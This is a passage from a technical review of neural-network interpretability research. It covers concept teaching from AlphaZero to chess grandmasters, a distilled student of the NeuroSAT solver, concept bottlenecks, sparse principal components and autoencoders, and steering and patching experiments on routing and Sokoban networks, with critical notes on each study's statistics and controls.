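Students learned much less from the random positions. In one set of results, the student was the version saved after 16,000 training iterations. After 50 passes over a small set of prototypes, it played new prototypes at a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play to reach. Schut and colleagues also say that prototypes of a random vector would bring no improvement.

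Students taught with prototypes also did better than the control students on random positions, which makes the lessons look less specific to the concept taught. The prototypes may just be good training material, perhaps because each has a clear plan and a clearly worse alternative. Teaching one concept and testing the student on another is a sharper test, and the preprint's appendix compares related and unrelated concepts.

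The choice of student led the researchers to discard 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the rest with a novelty test, which checks whether the main directions of activations from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector better than those from human games do. About 24 of every 1,000 candidates passed the first filter, and 17 or 18 passed both. The remaining concepts are teachable partly because the researchers selected them for teachability. The training curves for these concepts are good evidence that some teachable concepts exist, but most vectors found by this method aren't teachable.

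### The study with grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1, they solved puzzles without help. In phase 2, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

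| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The article gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, and the researchers call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Given these results and a total gain of 11 puzzles, a standard error calculated across the 13 concepts can't be below about 0.3, so the average gain is at most about 2.8 standard errors from zero, not seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes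 would be rises about 5% of the time. The evidence for learning is therefore real but modest, and the researchers call their work a proof of concept.

Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters were not given control lessons. They may have improved because they learned that AlphaZero's moves tend to be surprising and started to look for such moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it is less likely for such strong players, who already search for non-obvious ideas. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would test this. The player who scored zero in phase 1 also gained the most, and the player who scored highest gained the least. This pattern would appear if some players had drawn harder puzzles in phase 1.

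The grandmasters never saw names for the concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move and an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers describe what the two puzzles have in common, but warn that their description may not fully capture the concept. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

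Chess therefore provides some evidence that people can learn a pattern from a network without a label for it. In SAT, by contrast, researchers had defined all five NeuroSAT labels before the network existed. There was nothing new to teach a person, so Shoham and colleagues tested teachability on another network.

### A simplified student for NeuroSAT

They simplified NeuroSAT in two stages. In the first, they replaced each LSTM with a plain recurrent layer and trained the network as before, on formulas labelled satisfiable or unsatisfiable. In the second, they removed the clauses' memory, so that each clause embedding depends only on the current literal embeddings. They also stopped giving each literal its opposite's embedding as a separate input and used the difference between the two instead. One round of this student network is

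C ← tanh(FC(sum of the embeddings of the clause's literals))

L ← tanh(FC(sum of the embeddings of the literal's clauses) + FC(L − Flip(L)))

where C and L are the clause and literal embeddings, FC is a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The student has 91% fewer parameters than NeuroSAT.

Shoham and colleagues could not train this network on the satisfiability label, so they trained it to imitate NeuroSAT. They attached small linear networks to the teacher and the student, one for literals and one for clauses, that compress an embedding from 128 numbers to 64 and expand it back to 128. The loss was the mean squared difference between the teacher's 64 numbers and the student's, because matching all 128 directly did not work. Each training step adjusted the clause embeddings with the literal embeddings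 fixed, then did the reverse, over 50 rounds of message passing.

The loss as described is incomplete, because both compressing networks could turn every embedding into zeros, which would make the difference zero without the student learning anything. Something must have prevented this, perhaps a penalty for failing to rebuild the original 128 numbers, which would also give the expanding half a purpose.

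The preprint contradicts itself about how well the student did. The main text describes its accuracy as identical to NeuroSAT's, and uses the same word for the version from the first stage. The appendix gives these shares of random formulas solved:

| Density | NeuroSAT | Plain recurrent version | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 67% | 70% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% | 32% |
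| 4.2 | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| 4.25 | 43% | 26% | 16% |

The student solves fewer formulas than its teacher at every density in the table, and less than half as many at the two highest. Some of the differences may be noise, since NeuroSAT's rate rises from 48% to 58% between densities 4.1 and 4.2, where formulas should be getting harder. But noise is unlikely to explain why the student is 16 to 35 points behind at all five densities. On planted instances the student does about as well as NeuroSAT, with a success rate of at least 96%. The claim of identical accuracy therefore holds only for the easier formulas.

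### What the student copied

The student's training used none of the five labels, such as a variable's support, its appearance count or its place in the backbone. The student received a compressed copy of everything NeuroSAT computes, round by round, so any property that survived the compression would have passed to it, including properties that nobody has named. The experiment is evidence that a simpler network can carry much of NeuroSAT's representation, but not that "support" is the right name for any part of it, because the procedure would have been the same if the labels had been wrong.

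Shoham and colleagues also found the five patterns in the student's embeddings. Successful copying would produce these patterns, so finding them does not independently confirm the labels.

The failure to train on the satisfiability label is just as hard to interpret. A formula with 40 variables and 170 clauses has 80 literals and 170 clauses to embed. Matching 64 numbers for each over 50 rounds gives the student 800,000 targets, while the satisfiability label gives it a single bit. Copying also provides targets for every round, whereas the label provides feedback only at the end of the run. Many networks would train more easily by copying, whatever concepts the teacher held. The failure may also be avoidable, since Hůla and colleagues trained a much smaller NeuroSAT on that label alone by starting with small formulas.

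Comparing the teacher, NeuroSAT, with the student tests the labels better than the experiment's intended test does. The two networks match closely on the measures behind the labels. In the dense set, 89% of the clauses that some variable supports had positive PC1 values in both networks, and both gave contradictory values to 3.2% of variables. In solved runs, between 80% and 88% of the student's variables had PC1 values in the range for their support, against 76% to 92% for NeuroSAT. Yet the student solved far fewer of the hard formulas. The labels, as measured, therefore miss something that matters for solving them, possibly information outside PC1 and PC2 or the way embeddings change in the early rounds.

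(The figures for failed runs should be treated with caution. In the student's failed runs, 0% of the variables with support 1 fall in their range, compared with 65% for support 2 and 73% for support 3. That is probably an error in the table.)

Shoham and colleagues say they would have liked to force the teacher and student to have the same main components, but that principal component analysis cannot be differentiated, as training requires. They could have computed the teacher's PC1 and PC2 once and kept them fixed. A literal's position along a fixed direction is a weighted sum of its 128 numbers, which is easy to differentiate. Training a student to match only these two values for each literal and clause would have tested the labels more closely, by showing whether the part of the embedding that the labels describe is enough to solve formulas.

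### Networks trained on named concepts

Other researchers have trained networks directly on named concepts. In *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning* (2021; AAAI 2022), Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues trained message-passing networks to imitate classical graph algorithms one step at a time. At each step, the network first predicts a short list of yes-or-no concepts for every vertex, and a second small network computes the output from those predictions alone, a design called a concept bottleneck. The training data contained the correct value of every concept, so the names were fixed before training.

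One of the algorithms colours a graph in parallel. Every vertex has a priority. Once an uncoloured vertex has priority over its uncoloured neighbours, it takes the lowest colour that none of its neighbours has. The network had to learn seven concepts: whether the vertex is coloured, whether it has priority, and whether each of the five colours appears among its neighbours.

After training, Georgiev and colleagues turned the second network into logical rules by listing which combinations of concepts led to each output. They used a penalty during training to make it ignore irrelevant concepts, which keeps the rules short. In one rule, an uncoloured vertex takes colour 2 if it has priority, has a neighbour with colour 1 and has no neighbour with colour 2. They also tried all combinations of concepts to find out when the algorithm should continue, and found that colouring continues as long as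 some vertex is uncoloured.

The networks trained on graphs with 20 vertices. On graphs with 100 vertices, they got 99.1% of the final colours right, the same as an ordinary network without a bottleneck. Replacing the second network with the extracted rules did not change this figure. For Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a graph, the training graphs had only eight vertices. On 100 vertices, the bottleneck network got 91.3% of the final outputs right, the rules got 91.2%, and the ordinary network got 86.7%.

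Because the rules work almost as well as the network they replace, the yes-or-no concepts contain nearly all the information needed to produce the output. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between an embedding and a label. The experiment with priorities also supports this conclusion. Almost all the colouring concepts became less accurate together whenever the network misjudged priority. When Georgiev and colleagues supplied the correct priority throughout, the other concepts became almost perfectly accurate.

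However, the bottleneck constrains only the output. Each vertex's full embedding also passes directly to the next step, so the network's memory can hold information that no named concept describes. For example, the concept "has priority" may depend on quantities that the list doesn't include.

The method also requires someone to already know the algorithm. Georgiev and colleagues chose concepts that each algorithm relies on and trained the networks on the algorithm's correct steps, while NeuroSAT learned from one bit per formula and had no algorithm to copy. Their rules can't contain arithmetic, which excludes shortest-path algorithms because these add and compare distances. Support is a count, so it would have to be split into yes-or-no concepts such as "support is 0" and "support is 1". That might lose little information, as NeuroSAT seems to distinguish mainly between low and high support.

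For SAT, the closest equivalent is the network that Tönshoff and Grohe trained to predict a named concept, the backbone variables. Its predictions helped a conventional solver on some formulas. This is better evidence that the backbone is teachable than anything in the NeuroSAT study, but it doesn't show whether NeuroSAT represents the backbone. Unlike concept bottlenecks, Tönshoff and Grohe's main method gives the network no concepts to learn.

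### Lessons with the wrong concept

The NeuroSAT experiment has no control like the random positions in the chess study. Shoham and colleagues did not train a student on mismatched or random concepts, so it is impossible to tell how much of their student's success is due to the concepts.

One control would replace the teacher with an untrained NeuroSAT and keep the student, the compression and the loss the same. The student could probably imitate this teacher fairly well, since an untrained network also passes messages and encodes appearance counts, but it should fail to solve hard formulas. That failure would show that the original student's ability comes from what NeuroSAT learned in training, but it would not connect that ability to any label.

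Testing the labels requires lessons that differ only in the concept taught. After each round, researchers could read the teacher's current assignment from PC1 and use it to compute two quantities for every variable: its support, and the total number of clauses it makes true, including those that another variable also makes true. One student would learn to reproduce the assignment and the support, and another the assignment and the total. Both would get the same number of targets from the same formulas. The two quantities have a correlation of only about 0.5 on planted instances, so the lessons would differ substantially. If the student taught support solved more new formulas, the advantage would come from the concept. If both did equally well, the test would give no reason to prefer the label "support" over the total.

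A third student should learn only the assignment. Support can be computed from the assignment and the formula in about one round of message passing, so a student could work it out without being taught it. Then all three students might solve the same number of formulas, and the experiment would show only that the assignment is worth teaching.

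## Minimality: how little of the representation, and how few labels, are enough

The last condition in the definition is that a concept should carry no redundant information. For NeuroSAT, this raises two questions: how many of an embedding's 128 numbers a concept uses, and how many of the five labels a person needs to describe the network. Shoham and colleagues tested only the first, following the AlphaZero study, which looked for concept vectors with few non-zero entries.

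### Sparse principal components

An ordinary principal component is a weighted sum of all 128 numbers in an embedding. Sparse principal component analysis, a task also given to the clique network, allows only a few nonzero weights. There are about 9 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 16 of the 128 numbers, so practical methods approximate the best direction.

Shoham and colleagues computed PC1 and PC2 as before, then kept the 16 entries with the largest absolute values and set the other 112 to zero. They chose 16 by looking at how the embedding's entries were distributed, but the preprint omits the details.

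Merola (2019), in *SIMPCA*, gives two reasons to distrust this kind of truncation. First, the cut-off is subjective and its effect isn't known in advance. Second, the entries it keeps tend to be highly correlated with one another, because an entry's weight grows with its correlation with the component. If two entries always have the same value, they get equal weights, and truncation can keep both when one would be enough. So even if sixteen entries are enough, fewer might be too.

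### Results with 16 entries

Truncation changes only the direction along which researchers read the embeddings, and the network still computes with all 128 numbers. The table compares the two versions on the three sets of formulas.

| Measure | Sparse, 128 entries | Sparse, 16 | Dense, 128 | Dense, 16 | Planted, 128 | Planted, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables with a contradiction | 7.3% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
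| Supported clauses with positive PC1 | 61% | 61% | 89% | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| Variables that differ from the majority vote after round one | 0% | 14% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 17% |
| Variables with 3 to 5 appearances that lie closest to their own curve | 85% | 69% | 65% | 58% | 88% | 97% |
| The same, 6 or more appearances | 85% | 71% | 76% | 73% | 96% | 92% |

Truncating PC1 only slightly reduced how often it gave a satisfying assignment. The truncated PC1 solved the same share of random formulas as the full one at densities 4.0 to 4.25, and 96% instead of 100% at density 3.8.

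Truncating the direction clearly worsens its match with the majority vote. The preprint gives the differences as 0.14, 0.20 and 0.17 without a unit, while the same table lists 14.5, 20 and 18 for the version of NeuroSAT with plain recurrent layers. The first three numbers are almost certainly fractions and the others percentages, so the truncated direction disagrees with the majority vote on about one variable in six.

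Ties explain at most about half of the 20%, because x and not-x appear equally often for only about 11% of variables at density 4.1. In the other cases, the truncated direction must give a larger value to the literal that appears in fewer clauses. Round one contributes only 1/500 of the averaged covariance matrix, so a direction that fits the later rounds well can easily fit the first one badly.

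Truncating PC1 weakens the support label more than the clause figures suggest. With the full PC1, the ranges for support 0 and support 1 in the dense set do not overlap. With the truncated PC1, Shoham and colleagues chose new ranges, 0 to 0.5 for support 0 and 0.3 to 0.87 for support 1. These overlap between 0.3 and 0.5, so the label loses its only clean boundary, even though the share of variables in range rises from 81% to 98% for support 0 and from 76% to 81% for support 1.

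Truncation also removes a difference among the failed runs, where far-off runs had matched support less well than near misses. With 16 entries, the shares in range for support 1, 2 and 3 are 53%, 51% and 58% in near misses and 50%, 54% and 63% in far-off runs. Solved runs still do better than both, at 75% to 81%.

### Why 16 entries are enough

Most of the agreement in the table follows from how much of the variance PC1 accounts for. Write S for the covariance matrix, λ₁ for its largest eigenvalue and vᵢ for PC1's weight on entry *i*. The squared correlation between entry *i* and the PC1 value is

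λ₁ vᵢ² / Sᵢᵢ

The average of this over all entries, weighted by their variances Sᵢᵢ, is λ₁ divided by the total variance, or about 0.9 for NeuroSAT. The entries that vary most are therefore close to scaled copies of PC1, and a few of them, perhaps even one, would recover most literals' signs. The preprint doesn't repeat the measurements with 16 randomly chosen entries, which would show whether the 16 largest have any special role.

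The ranges in the dense set also give a rough estimate of how PC1's weight is spread. Truncating PC1 to 16 entries shrinks the limits of the ranges from 3.2 to 1.0, from 2.8 to 0.87 and from 2.4 to 0.75, each to about 31% of its original size. On average, a value along the truncated direction equals the full PC1 value times the share of PC1's squared length that the 16 entries hold. So if Shoham and colleagues did not rescale the direction after truncating it, those entries hold about 31% of the squared length and the other 112 hold the rest. PC1's weight is therefore spread over many entries, and the truncated version works because the embedding repeats the same information many times.

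Evidence that a solver needs only a few numbers must come from a network that has only those numbers. For example, Hůla and colleagues trained a smaller NeuroSAT that matched the original's accuracy with 16 numbers per embedding.

### Sparsity and rotation

Counting non-zero entries makes sense only if the individual entries mean something. A concept that lies along (1, 0) uses one entry. Rotate the space by 45 degrees and the same concept lies along (0.71, 0.71) and uses two. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes when a network cannot tell the difference. If one layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂, then for any rotation O

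W₂O⁻¹ · OW₁x = W₂W₁x

so the second layer can undo the rotation, and a single entry could stand for anything.

NeuroSAT does not have this freedom, because its LSTMs apply tanh and other functions to each entry separately. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, trained small image networks that applied tanh along directions other than the coordinate axes. The embeddings clustered around those directions instead of the axes, which is good evidence that the function causes the alignment. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared copies of larger image networks trained from different random starts and found that their embeddings matched better along the original axes than after a random rotation.

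The axes may therefore matter in NeuroSAT too, although *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) warns that concepts need not line up with special axes. Randomly rotating NeuroSAT's embeddings before truncating PC1 would provide a baseline. A random direction in 128 dimensions has about half of its squared length in its 16 largest entries, compared with an estimated 31% for PC1. By that estimate, PC1 is less aligned with the axes than a typical random direction.

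### How the five labels overlap

Two of the five labels can be computed from the number of clauses that contain x and the number that contain not-x. The sum of these counts is the appearance count, and the sign of their difference gives the majority vote.

The backbone label overlaps with the support label, because a backbone variable cannot have support 0 in a solved formula. The SATLIB result for solved runs was therefore evidence for the support label but not additional evidence for the backbone label.

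Support and appearance count are also related, because under a random assignment a variable supports about an eighth of the clauses that contain it. At density 4.1, that is about 1.5 clauses out of 12.3. Their correlation across variables is √(1/8), or about 0.35, under a random assignment and closer to 0.4 under a satisfying one. Because they overlap only partially, it is possible to separate them.

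The worked formula from the first section contains a small test. With all four variables true, it gives these values:

| Variable | Appearance count | Clauses it makes true | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| w | 3 | 2 | 0 |

x and w differ only in support, and x and y differ only in appearance count. If distance from zero on PC1 follows support, x and y should be equally far from zero, and z and w closer. If it follows appearance count, y should be furthest, then x and w together, then z. If it follows the number of clauses a variable makes true, x, y and w should be together, and z closer to zero.

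Four variables are too few to settle this, but an ordinary formula has many groups of variables that appear equally often. Among 1,500 variables at density 4.1, about 170 appear exactly 12 times. In a typical solution, 46% of the clauses have a single true literal, so roughly 23 of these variables have support 0, 51 have support 1, 50 have support 2 and 30 have support 3. Researchers could match variables on both appearance count and the number of clauses they make true, then compute the rank correlation between support and distance from zero within each group. A correlation near zero would make the support label redundant. They could then fix support and vary the appearance count, testing both PC1 and the arch formed by PC1 and PC2.

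A comparison of backbone variables with other variables should match the two groups on both support and appearance count. If their embeddings were then the same, the backbone label would be unnecessary.

### Counting in bits

A more general way to compare descriptions is to count the bits they take. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) measures how concise an explanation built on a sparse autoencoder is by counting the bits needed to describe which dictionary entries are active and how strongly.

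*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses the same idea to test whether a concept should take up one direction or several. Suppose a dictionary has 512 entries, of which 16 are active. Naming the active ones takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose 16 from 512, about 99 bits. If the entries come in 256 fixed pairs and 8 pairs are active, naming the pairs takes only about 49 bits. On the embeddings of vision networks, the shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four dimensions. In NeuroSAT, the appearance count follows curves in the plane of PC1 and PC2, so a method that allows each concept only one direction would have to split the count up.

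Counting bits is a poor way to decide how many of the SAT labels are worth keeping. An assignment to 1,500 variables takes 1,500 bits. The support of every variable adds none, because it can be computed from the formula and the assignment. Appearance count, majority vote and the backbone can be computed from the formula alone. By this measure, a description that includes the formula needs only the "assignment" label. But an exact solver may take a long time to find the backbone, so a network that represented it would have done a lot of computation that the bit count doesn't measure.

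In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same problem with their method. It looks for short descriptions of the parameters a network uses on each input, which they call a proxy for a short description of the computation. They say there is not yet a principled, general way to measure how computationally simple a part is.

### Short descriptions that are wrong

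Bushnaq and colleagues also show how a short description can mislead. They split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts and looked for those behind a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With only six parts kept, the probability rose to 0.895. But when the researchers restored the discarded parts in whatever amounts most damaged the prediction, the probability fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts, selected to withstand this test, kept it at 0.443. The six parts were enough to produce the answer on their own, but they left out the parts that suppress competing predictions.

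Removing items one at a time does not guarantee the shortest description either. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a circuit whose output equals its second input, x₂. One component computes x₁, and another computes whether exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true. Together they determine x₂, and neither can be removed from the pair without losing the answer, yet a third component computes x₂ by itself. Similarly, a list of labels could be longer than it needs to be even if each label seemed necessary.

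Sparse autoencoders have a related problem when researchers allow too few active entries. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial embeddings from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An autoencoder allowed 11 active entries recovered the features exactly. An autoencoder limited to 5 mixed correlated features, yet its reconstruction error (2.73) was lower than that of the true features under the same limit (4.88). Support and appearance count are correlated, so an autoencoder trained on a SAT solver could blend them into one entry that a person would reasonably call "support".

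Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest a way to check whether the number of active dictionary entries is right. In their artificial data, the average similarity between entries was lowest when that number was correct. Narad and colleagues tried only 1% and 10% active entries for their routing solver, and they could use this check to choose among more values.

Two codes of the same length and accuracy can keep different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with pairs of reconstructions that have equal error and sparsity, each of which preserves a quantity that the other distorts. Deshpande also trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small with an extra term that rewards keeping quantities readable by linear probes. The term brought probe predictions from the reconstructions 10.6% to 11.4% closer to those from the original embeddings and barely changed the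 reconstruction error.

His analysis also shows why variance understates what a small direction can hold. Dropping a direction with variance σ² costs σ² in reconstruction error, but its cost in readability is

(σ² / (σ² + r))²

where r is set by the probe's penalty on large weights. Measure variance as a percentage of the total and let r be 0.1. PC1, with 90%, then has a readability cost of almost 1, and a direction with only 0.5% has a cost of 0.69. Dropping the small direction adds 180 times less reconstruction error than dropping PC1 does, but it loses about 70% as much readable information.

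The directions beyond PC1 and PC2 in NeuroSAT's embeddings could hold readable information despite their small variance. To test this, researchers could remove PC1 and PC2 from the recorded embeddings and train probes on what remains, for example to predict which variables will flip in the next round. If those probes beat probes that receive only the five labels, the embeddings would contain useful information that the labels don't cover.

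## Interventions: does the solver use what the label names?

Even if a probe found useful information outside PC1 and PC2, it would not show whether NeuroSAT uses that information. Testing this requires an intervention. Researchers have intervened on networks for route planning, a box-pushing puzzle and a simple form of SAT.

### Ablation, patching and steering

An ablation removes part of an embedding and measures how much worse the network does. The simplest version sets numbers to zero, as Zhang and colleagues did with two dimensions of LEHD's embeddings. But if a number always lies between 40 and 60, the later layers have never received a zero there, and the network may do much worse just because the input is unusual, whatever the number represented. Mean ablation instead replaces the number with its average over many runs, which removes what is specific to the current problem but keeps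 the number at its usual size.

Activation patching replaces an embedding with one that the network computed for another item or problem. Researchers can use the difference between the two items to predict how the output should change.

Steering adds a vector to an embedding, usually the direction that a probe has learned. If the probe's score for an embedding h is w·h, the steered embedding is

h′ = h + α w / ‖w‖²

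This raises the probe's score by α, because w·w / ‖w‖² = 1. For a probe over several candidates, α = 5 would multiply this candidate's odds against any other by e⁵, or about 148.

A large enough change to almost any embedding will alter the output, so each method needs controls. For steering, the usual control pushes the embedding by the same length in a random direction. In 128 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the probe's direction, so the push hardly moves the probe's score. For ablation, the control removes the same number of components from somewhere else. A third check compares the altered embedding with ordinary ones, because a network's response to a state it never reaches is weak evidence of how it normally works. The label must also predict which way the output will change, because many different labels could explain a drop in performance alone.

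### Look-ahead in LEHD

Askari and colleagues trained linear probes to predict LEHD's later moves. At each step of a tour, the probe scores every unvisited city and picks the one with the highest score. The pick is correct if LEHD visits that city a given number of steps later, whether or not that is a good choice. The table gives the accuracy of probes on the fifth of LEHD's six decoder layers, on 100-city maps.

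| Steps ahead | All cases | Cases where LEHD passes over the nearest city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 86.0% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 58.1% | 39.4% |
| 4 | 32.9% | 30.1% |
| 5 | 22.4% | 19.7% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 15.2% |

Probe accuracy two steps ahead was 82% in the sixth layer and 76% to 78% on 500-city maps. Random guessing would be right about 4% of the time over a whole 100-city tour. Probes on AM and POMO did nearly as well on the next move but much worse on later ones.

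A probe could predict many moves from nearness alone. The last column checks for this but does not rule out every shortcut. When LEHD skips the nearest city, it may often visit that city on the next step, so "the nearest city" could be a decent guess for two steps ahead. A probe given only distances would show how good that guess is, but the study does not report one.

To test whether LEHD uses this information, the researchers took its two most probable next cities, the favourite and the runner-up. They forced LEHD to choose the runner-up and recorded the cities it visited two to five steps ahead on that route. They then returned to the original choice and steered the embeddings of those four later cities, each along the probe direction for its step, leaving the embeddings of the favourite and the runner-up unchanged.

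With α = 5, the runner-up's score rose relative to the favourite's. Neither random pushes of the same length nor pushes to cities much later on the route had this effect. LEHD computes each city's final score from that city's own final embedding, so the effect must have reached the runner-up through an attention layer. This is good evidence that LEHD's choice of the next city depends on what it encodes about the cities that follow.

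The steered embeddings stayed fairly close to the originals. At α = 5, the push was 25% as long as the embedding, and the cosine between the old and new embeddings was 0.97. At α = 10, the push was 50% as long and the cosine was 0.90. But these figures don't show whether LEHD ever produces embeddings like the steered ones. LEHD's strong values are in fewer than 20 dimensions, so even a modest push in a dimension outside those could be unusual.

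The result is also limited because the researchers report the average shift in score, not how often LEHD changed its move. The control cities came later on the route, so they were probably farther away on the map and would matter less to the immediate choice regardless of how LEHD makes it. A stricter control would steer cities that are as close as the planned ones but lie on neither route.

The researchers also moved the cities themselves, without editing the embeddings. At steps where the runner-up had a probability above 20%, they moved the later cities on its route closer together. LEHD's preference shifted towards the runner-up, and POMO's shifted much less. Shortening a route makes it a better choice, so this shows that LEHD responds to cities beyond the next one, but not how it represents them.

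### Where the tour has to end

A tour must return to its start, so a good solver has to take the starting city into account until the end. Askari and colleagues first replaced the current city's embedding, and then the starting city's, with an average embedding. Replacing the current city's embedding harmed the prediction of the next move much more than replacing the starting city's.

They then replaced the start's embedding with that of a "donor", another city already visited on the tour. This intervention is unusually clean for LEHD because the decoder receives nothing about the visited part of the tour except the start and the current city. An ordinary run could therefore reach the patched state if it had begun at the donor. The correct response is to finish the tour at the donor.

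To measure the response, the researchers compared the order in which LEHD visited the remaining cities with and without the patch. They used the longest common subsequence, the largest set of cities that appear in the same order in both lists, as a share of all the cities in a list. If the orders are ABCDE and ACBDE, four of the five cities (A, B, D and E) keep their order, so the agreement is 0.8. They also compared the patched order with the reverse of the original order. Two unrelated orders of 50 cities would score about 0.2. The angle in the table is between the original start and the donor, as seen from the current city.

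| Angle | LEHD, same order | LEHD, reversed order | POMO, same order | POMO, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 0.769 | 0.147 | 0.963 | 0.030 |
| 60° to 90° | 0.612 | 0.302 | 0.965 | 0.036 |
| 120° to 150° | 0.428 | 0.489 | 0.963 | 0.042 |
| 150° to 180° | 0.391 | 0.544 | 0.963 | 0.052 |

When the donor lies on the opposite side, LEHD often goes round the remaining cities the other way, which makes sense if the tour now has to end there. The donor's direction matters more than its distance, as donors in a similar direction but at least 30% nearer or further away have the smallest effect on LEHD's next move. POMO also receives the start's embedding, but its order hardly changes wherever the donor is.

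AM's results fall between theirs. Between steps 20 and 45, its same-order agreement fell from 0.63 for the smallest angles to 0.35 for angles of 120° to 150°, but its agreement with the reversed order never rose above 0.27. AM normally picks its own starting city, and the patch affected it less when the researchers chose the city.

The result for LEHD only partly holds in vehicle routing, where the depot takes the place of the start. On 500-customer problems with the depot patched, LEHD's same-order agreement fell from 0.50 at small angles to 0.12 at large ones, but its reversed-order agreement stayed at about 0.12 throughout. Askari and colleagues explain that the patch often sends the vehicle to entirely different customers. POMO's agreement was at most 0.17 at any angle, so it also lost the stability it showed on ordinary tours.

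### The sweep of AM and POMO

POMO's insensitivity to the start fits another finding by Askari and colleagues, that AM tends to go round the map anticlockwise and POMO clockwise. A solver that circles the whole map will end up near its start without steering back to it.

As they go round, both networks also swing between the edge of the map and its interior. To measure this, the researchers divided the cities into layers by repeatedly removing those on the convex hull. They counted a swing each time a tour left the outermost band, got at least about halfway to the centre and came back. AM and POMO did this much more often than LEHD.

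The evidence for this label is mainly behavioural. The researchers measured tours but did not alter any embedding to make a network sweep the other way. However, they did train a version of POMO on clustered maps, and it swung back and forth within each cluster before moving on. Its tours on uniform 500-city maps were 24.6% longer than optimal, compared with 34.0% for the ordinary version and 1.6% for LEHD. The training data therefore affect the behaviour, but where it arises in the network is unknown. AM's behaviour also depends on the problem, with a slight clockwise tendency in vehicle routing.

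### Planned routes in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and probably harder.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that plays this puzzle and tested them with interventions. The network, a design called DRC, learned from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game's rules. It has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and runs through all three layers three times before each move. Each square exchanges information with its neighbours in every pass, so the network does message passing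 on a grid.

The researchers chose two concepts in advance: the direction from which the player will next step onto a square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). Both depend on what the network does later in the game, so the researchers had to run each game to the end to find the correct values. Linear probes with only 160 weights predicted both concepts from the network's 32 numbers for a square far better than similar probes on the raw board.

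Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the solution. They made 25 levels of each of two types, one where the player had to walk to the boxes and one where a box had to reach a target, and turned and mirrored them to get 200. The network normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route at every step, and a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the player or box had passed it. A trial succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The control used vectors of similar length from probes with random weights.

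| Layer steered | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did better than the random ones in every comparison, though only modestly for boxes in layer 1. The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any strong disturbance on the short route can turn the network away from it, and these levels have only one other route. Results also varied widely between the five random probes, with a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points for the player's route. Testing only one random direction could therefore have given a very high or very low success rate.

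In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the route that the probes decode changes to match the intervention within four steps. The intervention had not directly altered most of the squares on the new route. An intervention that only interfered with the choice of the next move would not produce a consistent new route across the board.

### Path channels

Steering along a probe's direction shows that the direction matters, but the network may store the information more simply than the probe suggests. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined each channel of another trained network of the same design. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers, called channels, for every square, which makes 96 channels in total. The researchers named 59 of them "path channels" because they are active on squares from which a box or the player will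 later move in a certain direction.

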